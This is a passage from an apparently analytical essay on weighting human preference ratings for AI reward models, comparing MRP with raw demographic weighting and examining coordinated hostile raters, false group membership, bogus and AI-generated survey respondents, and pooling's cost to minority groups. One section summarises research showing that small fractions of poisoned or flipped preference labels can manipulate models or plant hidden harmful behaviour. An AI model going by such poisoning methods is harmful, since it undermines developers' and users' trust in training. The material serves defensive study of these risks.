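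The reward model then learns to reproduce that share. If it gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $s$ is the inverse logit function, its loss is

$$L = -\tilde p\,\log s(r_A-r_B) - (1-\tilde p)\,\log s(r_B-r_A)$$

In the thousand-rater example with a unanimous small group, the soft label would be 52.0% under raw weighting and 50.5% under MRP. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the label, which is 0.08 under raw weighting and 0.02 under MRP. Pooling therefore reduces the reward for pleasing the four raters to about a quarter of what it is under raw weighting.

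Most training pairs have far fewer than a thousand raters, and many have only one. The model must then use each group's judgements of similar pairs to predict how that group would judge a given pair. To do this, it needs features of the answers, such as length or topic, and terms that let the effect of those features vary by group. If the features leave out what a group cares about, the soft label will mostly reflect everyone else's preferences.

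The other option is to keep the original choices and multiply each rater's contribution to the loss by an equivalent weight. In the example, raters from the small group would have weights of 2.5 instead of 10. If all thousand people rated the same pair, this would give the same loss as the soft label, because the loss is linear in the labels. When different raters judge different pairs, the two options give different losses.

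Negative weights would be a serious problem here because the training algorithm could reduce the loss without limit by assigning ever lower probability to a negatively weighted rater's choice. Developers would have to remove or limit such weights, which would change the population estimate the weights were meant to reproduce. Soft labels avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1.

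No published study appears to have compared a model trained on MRP estimates with one trained on raw demographic weights. Such a study would use the same set of rater judgements for both models and measure how well each predicts the choices of new raters, especially those from small groups. It should also change one rater's answers and retrain both models, to test whether a rater with less leverage on the estimate also has less effect on the model's behaviour.

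Some related experiments use group preferences without pooling them. Democratic Preference Optimization, described earlier, puts selection weights into the loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining different countries' preferences when training a small language model, Gemma-2B-it. It uses each country's distribution of answers to Pew Research Center surveys. Those surveys have far more than four respondents per country, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small groups.

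The closest existing work may be an experiment in *Whose Preferences?* by Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024). They asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups the same way. They trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's answers and averaged the classifiers with equal weight. The average predicted the judgements of people with particular combinations of attributes better than a single classifier that gave every answer equal weight.

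Better representation may not have caused the improvement. A classifier trained on one group's answers usually predicted that group's answers no better than classifiers trained on other groups did, and averaging several classifiers often improves predictions anyway. Every group also received equal weight, regardless of its share of the population.

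## Coordinated raters and false group membership

Partial pooling limits the influence of a lone hostile rater in a small group because a single answer is weak evidence about the group. When several hostile raters give the same answer, the evidence looks stronger, so the model pools the group less.

### Sixteen hostile raters join the small group

If 16 people who want answer A to win join the thousand raters and all claim to belong to the small group, the group will have 20 members, four of them honest. With the between-group spread τ still at 0.10, the group's pooling factor rises from 0.14 to 20/45, or 0.44. The common mean still counts for as much as 25 raters, but it is now weighed against 20 answers from the group instead of four.

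The block's leverage is how far the estimate moves if all 16 raters switch from B to A. This is 3.2 points under raw weighting, because they hold 16/20 of the group's 4% population share, and 2.4 points under MRP. Pooling therefore removes only a quarter of the block's leverage, although it removed three quarters of a single rater's.

The small group's own estimate accounts for 1.4 of those 2.4 points, and the common mean accounts for the other 1.0. The small group now supplies 11% of that mean, although it makes up 2% of the panel.

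If all the other raters are evenly split, the 16 votes for A raise the population result from 50% to 51.6% under raw weighting and to 51.2% under MRP. They distort the small group's estimate far more, raising it from 50% to 90% under raw weighting and to 70% under MRP. Anyone who published that estimate would report a strong preference for A, although the group's four honest members are evenly split.

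The pooling factor treats the raters' errors as independent, but sixteen accounts controlled by one person reflect only one opinion. An analyst who knew this could count them as a single rater, which would make the group's pooling factor 0.17. The rater effects described earlier do not solve the problem, because they link only answers from the same account.

A smaller τ reduces the block's leverage, from 2.9 points at τ = 0.20 to 1.9 points at τ = 0.05. Even with complete pooling, the block keeps 1.6 points because it makes up 1.6% of the panel.

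### When pooling gives the group more influence

The advantage of MRP shrinks as the block grows, and eventually reverses:

| Hostile raters | Size of small group | Block's leverage, no weighting | Raw weighting | MRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 points | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 20 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 38 | 42 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 96 | 100 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Raw weighting fixes the small group's total influence at 4 points, which is its share of the population, no matter how many people join. As the group grows, MRP pulls its estimate less toward the common mean, and the group's ratings contribute more to that mean. Once the group has 42 members, its total influence is greater under MRP than under raw weighting.

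At that size, the small group makes up 4% of the panel, so it is no longer under-represented. Partial pooling moves raw weights toward 1, which reduces the influence of under-represented groups and increases that of over-represented ones. A block large enough to make its group over-represented therefore benefits from pooling.

If the large groups stay the same size, the small group's total influence under MRP cannot exceed 5.9 points. Without weighting, there is no such limit, and a block of coordinated raters that outnumbered the honest raters would control most of the result.

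The crossover at 42 raters is the same for any value of τ above zero, because the large groups are the right size relative to one another. But the calculation assumes that τ stays fixed when the hostile raters answer, and in practice analysts often estimate τ from those same answers. It also treats the groups as interchangeable, so that the block pulls on all the large groups equally, whereas in practice the model usually pools toward a regression prediction.

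### How an extreme group weakens its own pooling

If the analyst estimates τ from the corrupted answers, the hostile raters can increase the estimate. Their answers make the groups appear to differ a lot, so the model pools every group less, including theirs.

In the basic example, all the large groups agree exactly, and a maximum-likelihood fit would leave τ at zero even after the 16 hostile raters arrived. Suppose instead that the large groups give A 40%, 47%, 53% and 60%, as in the earlier illustration of estimating τ, and that the four honest small-group raters are evenly split. Restricted maximum likelihood, a standard way to estimate such spreads, then gives a τ of about 8 points, which rises to 15 when the 16 hostile raters join.

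| | τ kept at 8 points | τ re-estimated at 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling factor of the small group | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Small-group estimate | 65% | 78% |
| Population estimate | 51.1% | 51.3% |

The change in τ adds little to the error in the population estimate but nearly doubles the error in the small group's estimate. It also affects groups with no hostile members. In another group, with four honest raters, the pooling factor would rise from 0.09 to 0.27, so chance variation in their answers would affect that group's estimate about three times as much.

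Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa (2021) prove an extreme version of this result in *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation*. As one group's observed mean moves infinitely far from the others, every group's estimate approaches its own observed mean, so pooling disappears. A hostile block cannot produce this extreme on a yes/no question, because vote shares stay between 0% and 100%, but it can still reduce pooling, as the example shows.

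Real data can have the same problem even when nobody is acting maliciously. Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal (2015), in *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model*, analysed poverty rates in 3,141 US counties. A standard model estimated a spread of 3.0 percentage points around its regression predictions. When they allowed for two kinds of county, they found a spread of 2.3 points for most counties and 7.9 points for about 7% of them. This minority had raised the standard model's estimated variance for all counties by about two thirds.

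A single extreme group affects τ much less when there are many groups. If the example had forty large groups instead of four, with the same scatter, the hostile block would raise τ only from 6.8 to 7.1 points. An informative prior on τ, or a value taken from earlier questions, also limits the effect.

It is impossible to tell from the group's average alone whether its members really differ or the sample is bad. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Bell and Huang, who point out that the two cases need opposite treatment. The estimate should rely more on the group's own data if the group really differs, and more on the regression prediction if the sample is bad. Some robust models barely pool an extreme group so that they can keep pooling the others, which would let a hostile block of raters control its group's estimate.

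### Errors in related groups

When the model pools toward a regression prediction, the block mainly affects groups that share its attributes.

Suppose a panel contains hundreds of White raters, 40 younger Asian raters and four older Asian raters, and half of each group chooses answer A. Sixteen hostile raters then join, falsely claiming to be older Asian people, and all choose A. The proportion of all Asian raters who choose A rises from 50% to 63%. An additive regression with no pooling and no interaction between age and ethnicity would estimate about 63% for both younger and older Asian people, even though no younger Asian rater changed their answer.

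Raw weighting on the full combinations would put older Asian people at 90% and leave younger Asian people at 50%. The additive model therefore makes a smaller error for older Asian people, the group that the hostile raters joined, but adds an error for younger Asian people. Its total error is larger than that of raw weighting if younger Asian people outnumber older ones by more than two to one in the population.

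Partial pooling of the ethnicity effect would reduce both errors. An interaction term would also confine more of the change to older Asian people, but it would give the hostile raters more control over that group's estimate.

To check for this kind of exposure, an analyst could add up the equivalent weights of accounts that joined on the same day or gave suspiciously similar answers, as Giordano and colleagues add up weights within demographic subgroups. The weights describe only small changes, so the analyst should then refit the model without those accounts.

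### How false members can outnumber real ones

Some raters report the wrong group without hostile intent, either by accident or to qualify for a paid study. Even when the rate of false reports is low, those from a large majority can outnumber the real members of a small group.

Let $p$ be the group's true share of the panel, and let $m$ be the proportion of everyone else who falsely claim to belong to it. If all real members report correctly, the false share of the apparent group is

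$$f = \frac{m(1-p)}{p+m(1-p)}$$

If 1% of the raters outside a group falsely claim to belong to it, about 8% of its apparent members are false when the group makes up 10% of the panel, and about 50% are false when it makes up 1%. In the original thousand-rater example, ten people from the large groups would be counted with the four real members, so 71% of the apparent members would be false.

If these ten people otherwise answer honestly, they hide a real difference. Suppose 90% of the small group's population and 50% of everyone else prefer A. The apparent group's expected mean is then 61%, so the 40-point difference shrinks to 11 points before any pooling. The combined leverage of the four real members also falls, from 4 points to 1.1 under raw weighting and from 1.0 to 0.7 under MRP.

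Neither method can undo the effect of false group membership, because both treat the reported group as correct. When false members make groups look alike, a model that estimates τ will probably pool the groups more strongly.

### Bogus answers in online polls

Survey researchers have found false answers concentrated in particular groups. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 experiment on an opt-in poll, in which people sign up instead of being selected at random. Among respondents who said they were Hispanic, 24% also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of the others. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to 0%.

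False answers like these can create an apparent difference in opinion. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center repeated the question in January 2024 with 5,140 members of a randomly recruited panel and found that 3% of every age group agreed. If the honest young people in the first poll also agreed at a 3% rate, at least 17% of the respondents who claimed to be under 30 must have given bogus answers.

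MRP could reduce this kind of error by pulling the estimate for young adults toward those for other age groups. But young adults are a large group, so the model might pool them very little in a national poll. The false difference between age groups would also increase τ if the analyst estimated it from these answers.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found the same concentration in a survey of 11,114 people. The survey included questions whose truthful answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station. Overall, 18% of respondents answered yes to at least one of these questions. The rate was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among White respondents.

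Mercer suggests two reasons why bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic. Researchers often look for people in these groups, so claiming to belong to one improves a person's chance of qualifying for a paid survey. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question, and many bogus respondents say yes to everything. A project that recruits human raters to fill demographic quotas also gives people an incentive to lie about their demographics, particularly to claim membership in the groups it most needs.

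Bogus respondents also tended to choose options near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, listing an answer first instead of later raised its share by an average of 7 percentage points overall and 12 points among Hispanic respondents. Randomising the order of two AI answers stops this habit from favouring either model, but the habit still adds noise and makes the group look evenly split.

Randomising the order of options does not remove errors that share a direction. Respondents who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump by 29 points when asked about the 2024 election, even though the candidates were listed in random order. In an earlier study that asked about 2020, respondents who said yes to almost everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many of them chose the winner. People who never communicate can therefore act like a coordinated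 block. Raters who don't read the answers might similarly favour a longer or more confident-looking one.

Removing people caught by the trap questions cut the average order effect among Hispanic respondents from 12 points to 5. But strict identity checks can remove honest raters. Keeping only people whose details matched a voter file raised the effect to 16 points, because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses.

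### Automated respondents

AI can now produce false raters that answer consistently. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent with an assigned age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and state. It kept its earlier answers in memory and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When instructed to favour one US political party, it changed its answers about candidates but still reported its assigned party affiliation.

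Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 automated respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. The race was close, so these figures apply more to polls with narrow leads than to polls in general.

When the analyst weights the sample, a false respondent's influence depends on the demographics it states. In the thousand-rater example, ten automated raters would have about 1 point of leverage under either method if they claimed to belong to the large groups. If they all claimed to belong to the small group, they would have 2.9 points under raw weighting and 1.8 under MRP.

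Researchers disagree about how common automated respondents are. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five detection tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. The online failures may include humans who pasted text or looked up answers, so they are not a direct count of AI agents.

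Another 2026 study found lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and created its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, also argue that Westwood and others have overstated the threat.

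Both studies found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere, so the choice of platform matters. But even a rate of 1% would put ten false raters in a panel of a thousand, and just one of them would be a quarter of a group of four.

The cost of evading detection may deter people who answer surveys for money. One agent in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues evaded detection on every test it faced, but its designer knew the tests in advance. Each survey also cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. Someone who wanted to change the ranking of a commercial AI model might accept that loss.

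People can coordinate fraud without AI. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people shared ways to get into paid surveys, and posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale. One person with several identities could enter the model as several independent raters.

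### Corrupted preference labels

Random errors usually have to be common before they do much damage to a trained model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random fraction of training pairs. One reward model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%.

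Targeted changes can have an effect at much lower rates. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier work in which changing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model, and adding 0.5% poisoned data gave a model a hidden harmful behaviour. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites PoisonBench, which tested a range of models and also found that small amounts of poisoned preference data had disproportionately large effects.

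How much corruption an attacker needs depends on their aim and on what they can change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add new data may need to add a large amount to mislead training on a fixed dataset. The low percentages therefore do not apply to every attack, and they do not show how many raters could change a model's general behaviour.

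Rankings can be even more sensitive when the leading models are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would most affect a ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Changing the top model on MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully designed questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

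This was a worst-case search with all the votes already known, so it does not mean that any two voters could change the leader. Huang and colleagues also summarise two studies of bad votes. In one, a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. In the other, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

None of these experiments tests demographic weighting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that modelling differences in people's preferences could stop attackers from exploiting an average. MRP models such differences, but it relies on group labels that an attacker can falsify.

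No published study appears to have compared raw demographic weighting with MRP on deliberately corrupted ratings. Giordano and colleagues come closest by testing how MRP responds when many answers change, but they do not simulate hostile raters or false group membership. *TPO* (2026) presents a training method that can protect against both poor performance in particular groups and corrupted labels. Its test on corrupted labels was run with the group protection off, so it does not show how the two protections work together.

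A fair comparison requires re-estimating τ after each corruption, because keeping it at its original value would make MRP look more robust than it is. It also requires varying the number of hostile raters, because MRP's advantage in the thousand-rater example is large with one hostile rater but gone by 38.

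## What partial pooling costs a small group that differs

Partial pooling shrinks the effect of a small group's answers whether the raters are hostile or really do think differently. In the second case, the estimate understates a real difference.

### How far the estimate misses

A group's pooling target is the common mean in the simplest model and the regression prediction in a fuller one. If the group's raters are honest and chance decided which members took part, their observed mean equals the group's true preference $\theta_j$ on average. Writing $t_j$ for the target, the expected estimate is $\lambda_j\theta_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,t_j$, so its bias is

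$$\text{E}[\hat\theta_j] - \theta_j = -(1-\lambda_j)(\theta_j - t_j)$$

The estimate loses a share $1-\lambda_j$ of the gap between the group's true preference and its target.

Suppose that 80% of the small group's population prefers answer A, while the four large groups split evenly. The common mean will be about 51%, 29 points below the small group's true figure. With four raters and a pooling factor of 0.14, the model removes 86% of that gap and estimates the small group's preference for A at about 55% on average. That estimate would make the group look almost evenly split.

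The loss is much smaller in the population estimate. If everybody had answered, A would have 51.2%, because a group that makes up 4% of the population and leans 30 points further toward A adds 1.2 points to an even split. Raw weighting recovers all 1.2 points on average, while MRP recovers only 0.3. About a third of that 0.3 comes from a slight rise in the large groups' estimates.

### Dissent and error shrink together

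Partial pooling cuts the group's contribution from 1.2 points to 0.3 and one rater's leverage from 1 point to 0.25. Both fall by three quarters, and they always fall by the same fraction as each other if the model is linear and τ is fixed.

In such a model, the equivalent weights do not depend on the answers. Suppose the other groups all share a preference $\theta_0$. The small group then moves the estimate away from $\theta_0$ by its total influence times its gap. Its total influence is $P_j$ under raw weighting and $n_j\,\ell_j^{\text{MRP}}$ under MRP, so the fraction of its contribution that survives is

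$$\frac{n_j\,\ell_j^{\text{MRP}}\,(\theta_j-\theta_0)}{P_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_0)} = \frac{\ell_j^{\text{MRP}}}{P_j/n_j}$$

The gap cancels. What remains is one rater's leverage under MRP divided by the same rater's leverage under raw weighting. Changing τ changes both quantities together:

| Between-group spread (τ) | Share of leverage and contribution kept | Group's contribution to the total | Group's expected estimate |
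|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.12 points | 50% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.17 | 52% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0.30 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.60 | 63% |
| No pooling | 100% | 1.2 | 80% |

An analyst who lowers τ to limit one strange rater's influence reduces an honest minority's influence to the same degree, which is a serious objection to using MRP mainly as a defence against outliers.

The equality doesn't hold if people outside the group share its view. In the earlier regression example, older White raters and younger Asian raters both leaned toward A, so the model predicted 69% for older Asian people. If the true figure for older Asian people were 80%, the expected estimate would be about 71%, even with the same pooling factor. Most of the group's view would be reflected in the total through other people's answers, and each of the four raters would still have little leverage. Groups therefore lose most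 when their attributes don't predict their opinions.

Estimating τ from the answers also breaks the equality, but it helps a hostile block in the same way it helps a group that really differs.

### When not pooling would be worse

Bias is only part of the error. A mean of four yes/no answers has no bias, but its standard error is about 25 points.

Suppose the analyst knows the common mean, and let $\delta$ be the gap between it and the group's true preference. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n_j$ without pooling. With pooling, it is

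$$\lambda_j^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_j} + (1-\lambda_j)^2\,\delta^2$$

The first term is the sampling noise that remains and the second is the squared bias. Substituting the formula for $\lambda_j$ and rearranging shows that pooling gives the lower expected error whenever

$$|\delta| < \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_j} + 2\tau^2}$$

When τ is 10 points, the break-even gap is 29 points for a group of four and 16 points for a group of 50. The table compares typical errors (square roots of expected squared errors) for a group whose true gap is 30 points.

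| Raters in the group | Pooling factor | Typical error without pooling | Typical error with pooling | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 25 points | 26 points | 29 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 249 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 14 |

For a group of four raters with a 30-point gap, the pooled estimate is slightly worse than the raw one, and both are poor. Pooling does more harm, relative to the raw estimate, in groups of 25 or 50. Those groups have enough raters to show their difference fairly clearly, but the model still removes half of it in a group of 25 and a third in a group of 50.

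The formula uses a variance of 0.25 for answers in every group. Yes/no answers vary less in a group where a large majority gives the same answer (0.16 when 80% say yes), so the table understates the accuracy of that group's unpooled mean. With the smaller variance, the break-even gap for four raters falls to about 25 points when the common mean is 50%.

If the assumed spread of true gaps is right, few groups should differ enough for pooling to make their estimates worse. When true gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, only 0.4% of groups with four raters exceed their break-even gap of 29 points. About 11% of groups with 50 raters exceed theirs, which is 16 points. But if the true standard deviation is 20 points and the analyst still uses 10, pooling makes the estimate worse for about 15% of the four-rater groups, and four answers are too few to identify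 which ones.

In this example, raw weighting and MRP have almost the same typical error for the population estimate. Random variation in who took part gives raw weighting a standard deviation of 1.8 points and MRP one of 1.6, but MRP also has a bias of 0.9 points, which brings its typical error to 1.8 as well.

### Lower total error, higher error for one group

Statisticians often justify shrinkage by a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. It applies when an analyst estimates three or more means at once, each from normally distributed data with the same sampling variance. Shrinking all the observed means toward a fixed point by the right amount gives a lower total expected squared error than using them unchanged, whatever the true means are. The same result holds for shrinking toward the average of the observed means if there are at least four means.

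James and Stein's estimator sets the amount of shrinkage from the data, so it hardly shrinks the observed means when they are widely scattered. If τ is chosen in advance, the means are shrunk by the same factor even when they are far apart.

The theorem is about the total squared error across groups, which can fall while the error for one group rises. Suppose there are ten groups of 50 raters, and the analyst pools toward a known mean of 50% with τ set to 10 points. Nine groups split evenly, and the tenth prefers A by 80% to 20%. Pooling reduces the typical error from 7.1 points to 4.7 in each of the nine groups but raises it from 5.7 to 10.7 in the tenth. The total squared error still falls by 35%.

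This can happen even with the James-Stein estimator. In the worst case, one group differs while the true means of all the others equal the shrinkage target. The expected squared error for the group that differs can then reach about K/4 times that of its own unpooled mean, where K is the number of groups. With 40 groups, that is ten times the squared error, or about three times the typical error. The similarity of the other groups leads to strong shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for the differing group away from its true value.

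An analyst who cares only about the average error over all groups should accept this tradeoff. It is much harder to accept if the same group always has the larger error. This could happen to a religious minority whose views on many prompts differ from what its members' age and ethnicity predict.

### Tests on state opinion

Researchers have been able to check MRP's accuracy on American states, because a national poll includes few people from most states but researchers can measure opinion in each state with large surveys. In *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, Lax and Phillips (2009) compared MRP with averaging the respondents in each state, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election.

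Both methods worked well with large samples. As the samples shrank, the simple averages became much less accurate, while MRP's accuracy barely changed. Lax and Phillips concluded that a single national poll of about 1,400 people could produce respectable state estimates.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, took 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 people, and treated those people as the whole population. For each question they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, ran MRP on every sample and compared the estimates with the known state averages. A sample this size would usually include fewer than 20 people from about half the states.

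The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 on the worst question to 0.91 on the best, with a median of 0.56. On 33 of the 89 questions it was below 0.50.

Buttice and Highton also averaged each state's estimates over the 200 samples, which cancels most of the random sampling error and leaves the bias. MRP's typical bias for a state was about half the standard deviation of true opinion between states.

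MRP's success depended mainly on how well the state-level predictors, presidential vote and religious conservatism, accounted for true differences between states, and on how much of the variation in opinion lay between states instead of within them. Thirteen questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research were high on both measures, and their average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the rest. The between-state share of the variance was 2.4% for those questions and 0.9% for the others. For yes/no answers, these shares correspond to standard deviations across states of at most about 8 and 5 percentage points.

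Simulations separated the two causes:

| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 |

"Large" here means that 4% of the variance lay between states. The 10-point spread in the thousand-rater example is close to that, so it is near the top of the range that Buttice and Highton found in real policy questions.

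Confidence intervals were a poor guide to which states had inaccurate estimates. In the simulations with strong predictors and large differences, 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time in only 28% of states. Doubling the sample to 3,000 hardly improved the estimates, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

Unpooled state averages tended to do even worse than MRP on the questions where MRP did badly, so none of this favours going back to them. The dispute is over whether MRP, though the better method, is good enough to use. In *Mister P* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog, Lax and Phillips agreed that researchers should use MRP with care. Buttice and Highton (2013) replied that it is hard to know when MRP has worked, since a researcher with one sample has no true values to check against.

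Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* cites earlier tests in which the choice of adjustment variables affected accuracy much more than the choice of weighting method. Adjusting on political variables as well helped more than adjusting on demographics alone. This is discouraging for AI ratings, where analysts often have only demographics.

### The independents of 2024

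The UK general election of July 2024 tested MRP on places that suddenly voted differently from how they had in the past. Pollsters had published forecasts for every constituency. Five independents won seats in Great Britain, four of them in Labour-held seats with many Muslim voters. The fifth was Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader, who won Islington North.

In *Election prediction models*, Rosenbaum checked 13 forecasting models, some based on MRP polls and others on mixtures of published polls. All 13 predicted the wrong winner in Birmingham Perry Barr, Blackburn, Dewsbury and Batley, and Leicester South.

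Forecast vote shares are more revealing than forecast winners, because a model can get the winner of a close race wrong through bad luck. The independent in Blackburn won by only 132 votes, according to UK Parliament's *Boundary set for England*. Peter Inglesby collected the forecast shares for each seat, on pages such as *Blackburn*, *Leicester South* and *Islington North*. The table compares the shares that five pollsters' MRP models gave to "other" candidates with the share the winning independent received.

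| | Blackburn | Leicester South | Islington North |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Survation | 9% | 8% | 33% |
| More in Common | 8% | 6% | 43% |
| Focaldata | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Savanta | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Winning independent | 27% | 35% | 49% |

Every forecast in the table is too low, which is what pooling would produce. Focaldata warned before the vote that MRP can suppress a small party's highest shares, and that its own model might underestimate independents in diverse seats. Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, calls this pattern attenuation, where a model puts a party too high where it is weak and too low where it is strong.

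Survation's model predicted no seats for "other" candidates, with an upper limit of one, but they won six (the five independents and the Speaker of the House of Commons, whom the main parties by convention do not oppose). In his review of the forecast, Hanretty reweighted the data to match the true national vote shares and ran the model again. It still gave "others" only about two seats, so most of the miss came from placing their votes in the wrong constituencies rather than from getting the national shares wrong.

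Missing predictors explain much of that. A constituency's previous result is usually one of the best predictors of its next one, but it didn't help here because "other" candidates had won less than 1% in each of the table's three seats in 2019. Rosenbaum suggests that the models gave too little weight to religion, as distinct from ethnicity. Twelve of the 13 also wrongly predicted that the Conservatives would lose Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population. In its own review, YouGov (2024) found that its single "Asian" category had been too broad, and that separating Indian voters from Pakistani and Bangladeshi voters would probably have improved its forecasts in some key seats.

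The estimate for Islington North supports the same explanation. More in Common's *General Election 2024 MRP* (2024) correctly showed Corbyn winning there, but gave "others" 6% in Leicester South. A model that pools its estimates can evidently allow for a strong independent when the pollster has some way of knowing about one. Corbyn was nationally famous, unlike the independents in Blackburn and Leicester South. The pollsters may have treated his seat as a special case, though, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

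Pooling and missing predictors are complementary explanations. In the bias formula, missing predictors widen the gap $\theta_j - t_j$, and pooling determines how much of that gap the local respondents can close. More in Common interviewed more than 13,000 people, or about 20 per constituency. A typical sample of 20 from Blackburn would have included five people who backed the independent, few enough that it was reasonable for the model to treat them as sampling noise.

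To undo some of the pooling, YouGov (2024) used an "unwinding" algorithm that learns from past elections how widely each party's share normally varies between seats, then widens the spread of its forecasts to match. Its figures for Blackburn and Leicester South were the highest of any model, but they were still 11 and 15 points too low. The algorithm could not have learned much about independents from past elections, because they had rarely done so well. Hanretty doubts the value of unwinding and thinks it hides faults in the sample.

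No one has published the forecasts that unpooled constituency samples would have given. With 20 people per seat, the estimated share for an independent on 27% would have a standard error of about 10 points, so some of those forecasts would have shown the surge and others would have shown one where none existed. Survation's MRP was again more accurate overall, with a typical error in vote share of 5.6 points compared with 7.6 for applying the same national swing to every seat, but it failed in the seats that differed most.

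### Averages and group-by-group decisions

How much this matters depends on what people do with the estimates. A developer who trains one model on the average preference needs only the population figure, and losing the small group's difference changes that figure by 0.9 points. But some decisions depend on each group separately. A developer might adopt a rule for a model's behaviour only if most people in every demographic group accept it. Similarly, Australia can amend its constitution only if a referendum wins both a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states.

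Suppose 60% of each large group accept a proposed rule but only 30% of the small group do. True support in the population is 58.8%, and the MRP estimate averages 59.7%, a harmless error. But the estimate for the small group averages 55%, so a majority of the group would appear to accept a rule that 70% of them reject.

Suppose the large groups' samples come out at exactly 60% yes. The small group's estimate then falls below 50% only if all four of its raters say no, and even then only to 49.8%. There is a 24% chance of that. The group's observed mean would fall below 50% if at least three of the four said no, which has a 65% chance.

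Raw means have the opposite fault, since they can make a small group appear to reject a rule that most of its members accept. If 60% of the group accept the rule, there is an 18% chance that at least three of its four raters will say no, and a 3% chance that all four will. With 20 such groups, the chance that at least one appears to reject the rule is 98%, so requiring every group's approval would block nearly every rule with this level of support. Pooling across so many groups would prevent these false vetoes, but it would also prevent real ones, because a group whose four raters all said no would still have an estimate just above 50%.

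The model's full posterior distribution is more useful than its central estimate alone. When one of the four raters says yes, the small group's estimate is 54%, but the model implies about a one-in-three chance that most of the group reject the rule. A developer could require that chance to be below a threshold such as 5% before counting a group as having approved. Few groups with only four raters would pass, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is about them. The calculation still depends on τ. With τ at 10 points, the model assumes that groups 30 points below the others are very rare, so it will understate the risk if they are in fact common.

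Scores that combine groups by multiplication fall between the two cases. Polis, the platform used for *Collective Constitutional AI*, can rank statements by multiplying each opinion group's level of agreement, so opposition in one group lowers the score. In the example, replacing the small group's true 30% with the pooled 55% would nearly double the score.

### Can four raters speak for a group?

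The statistical case against relying on four people is strong. If all four choose A, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the group that prefers A runs from 40% to 100%, so even a unanimous result doesn't establish that most of the group prefers A. If three of the four choose A, the interval runs from 19% to 99%. The ten unanimous Hispanic respondents in *Introduction to MRP* would raise the lower limit to 69%, but the tutorial treats even ten as too few to judge how far Hispanic opinion differs from everyone else's.

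These four raters signed up for paid online work. Nobody chose them to represent the rest of their group, and they never agreed to do so. Multiplying their answers by ten treats them as representatives anyway, and implies that people of one ethnicity or religion are more alike than they usually are.

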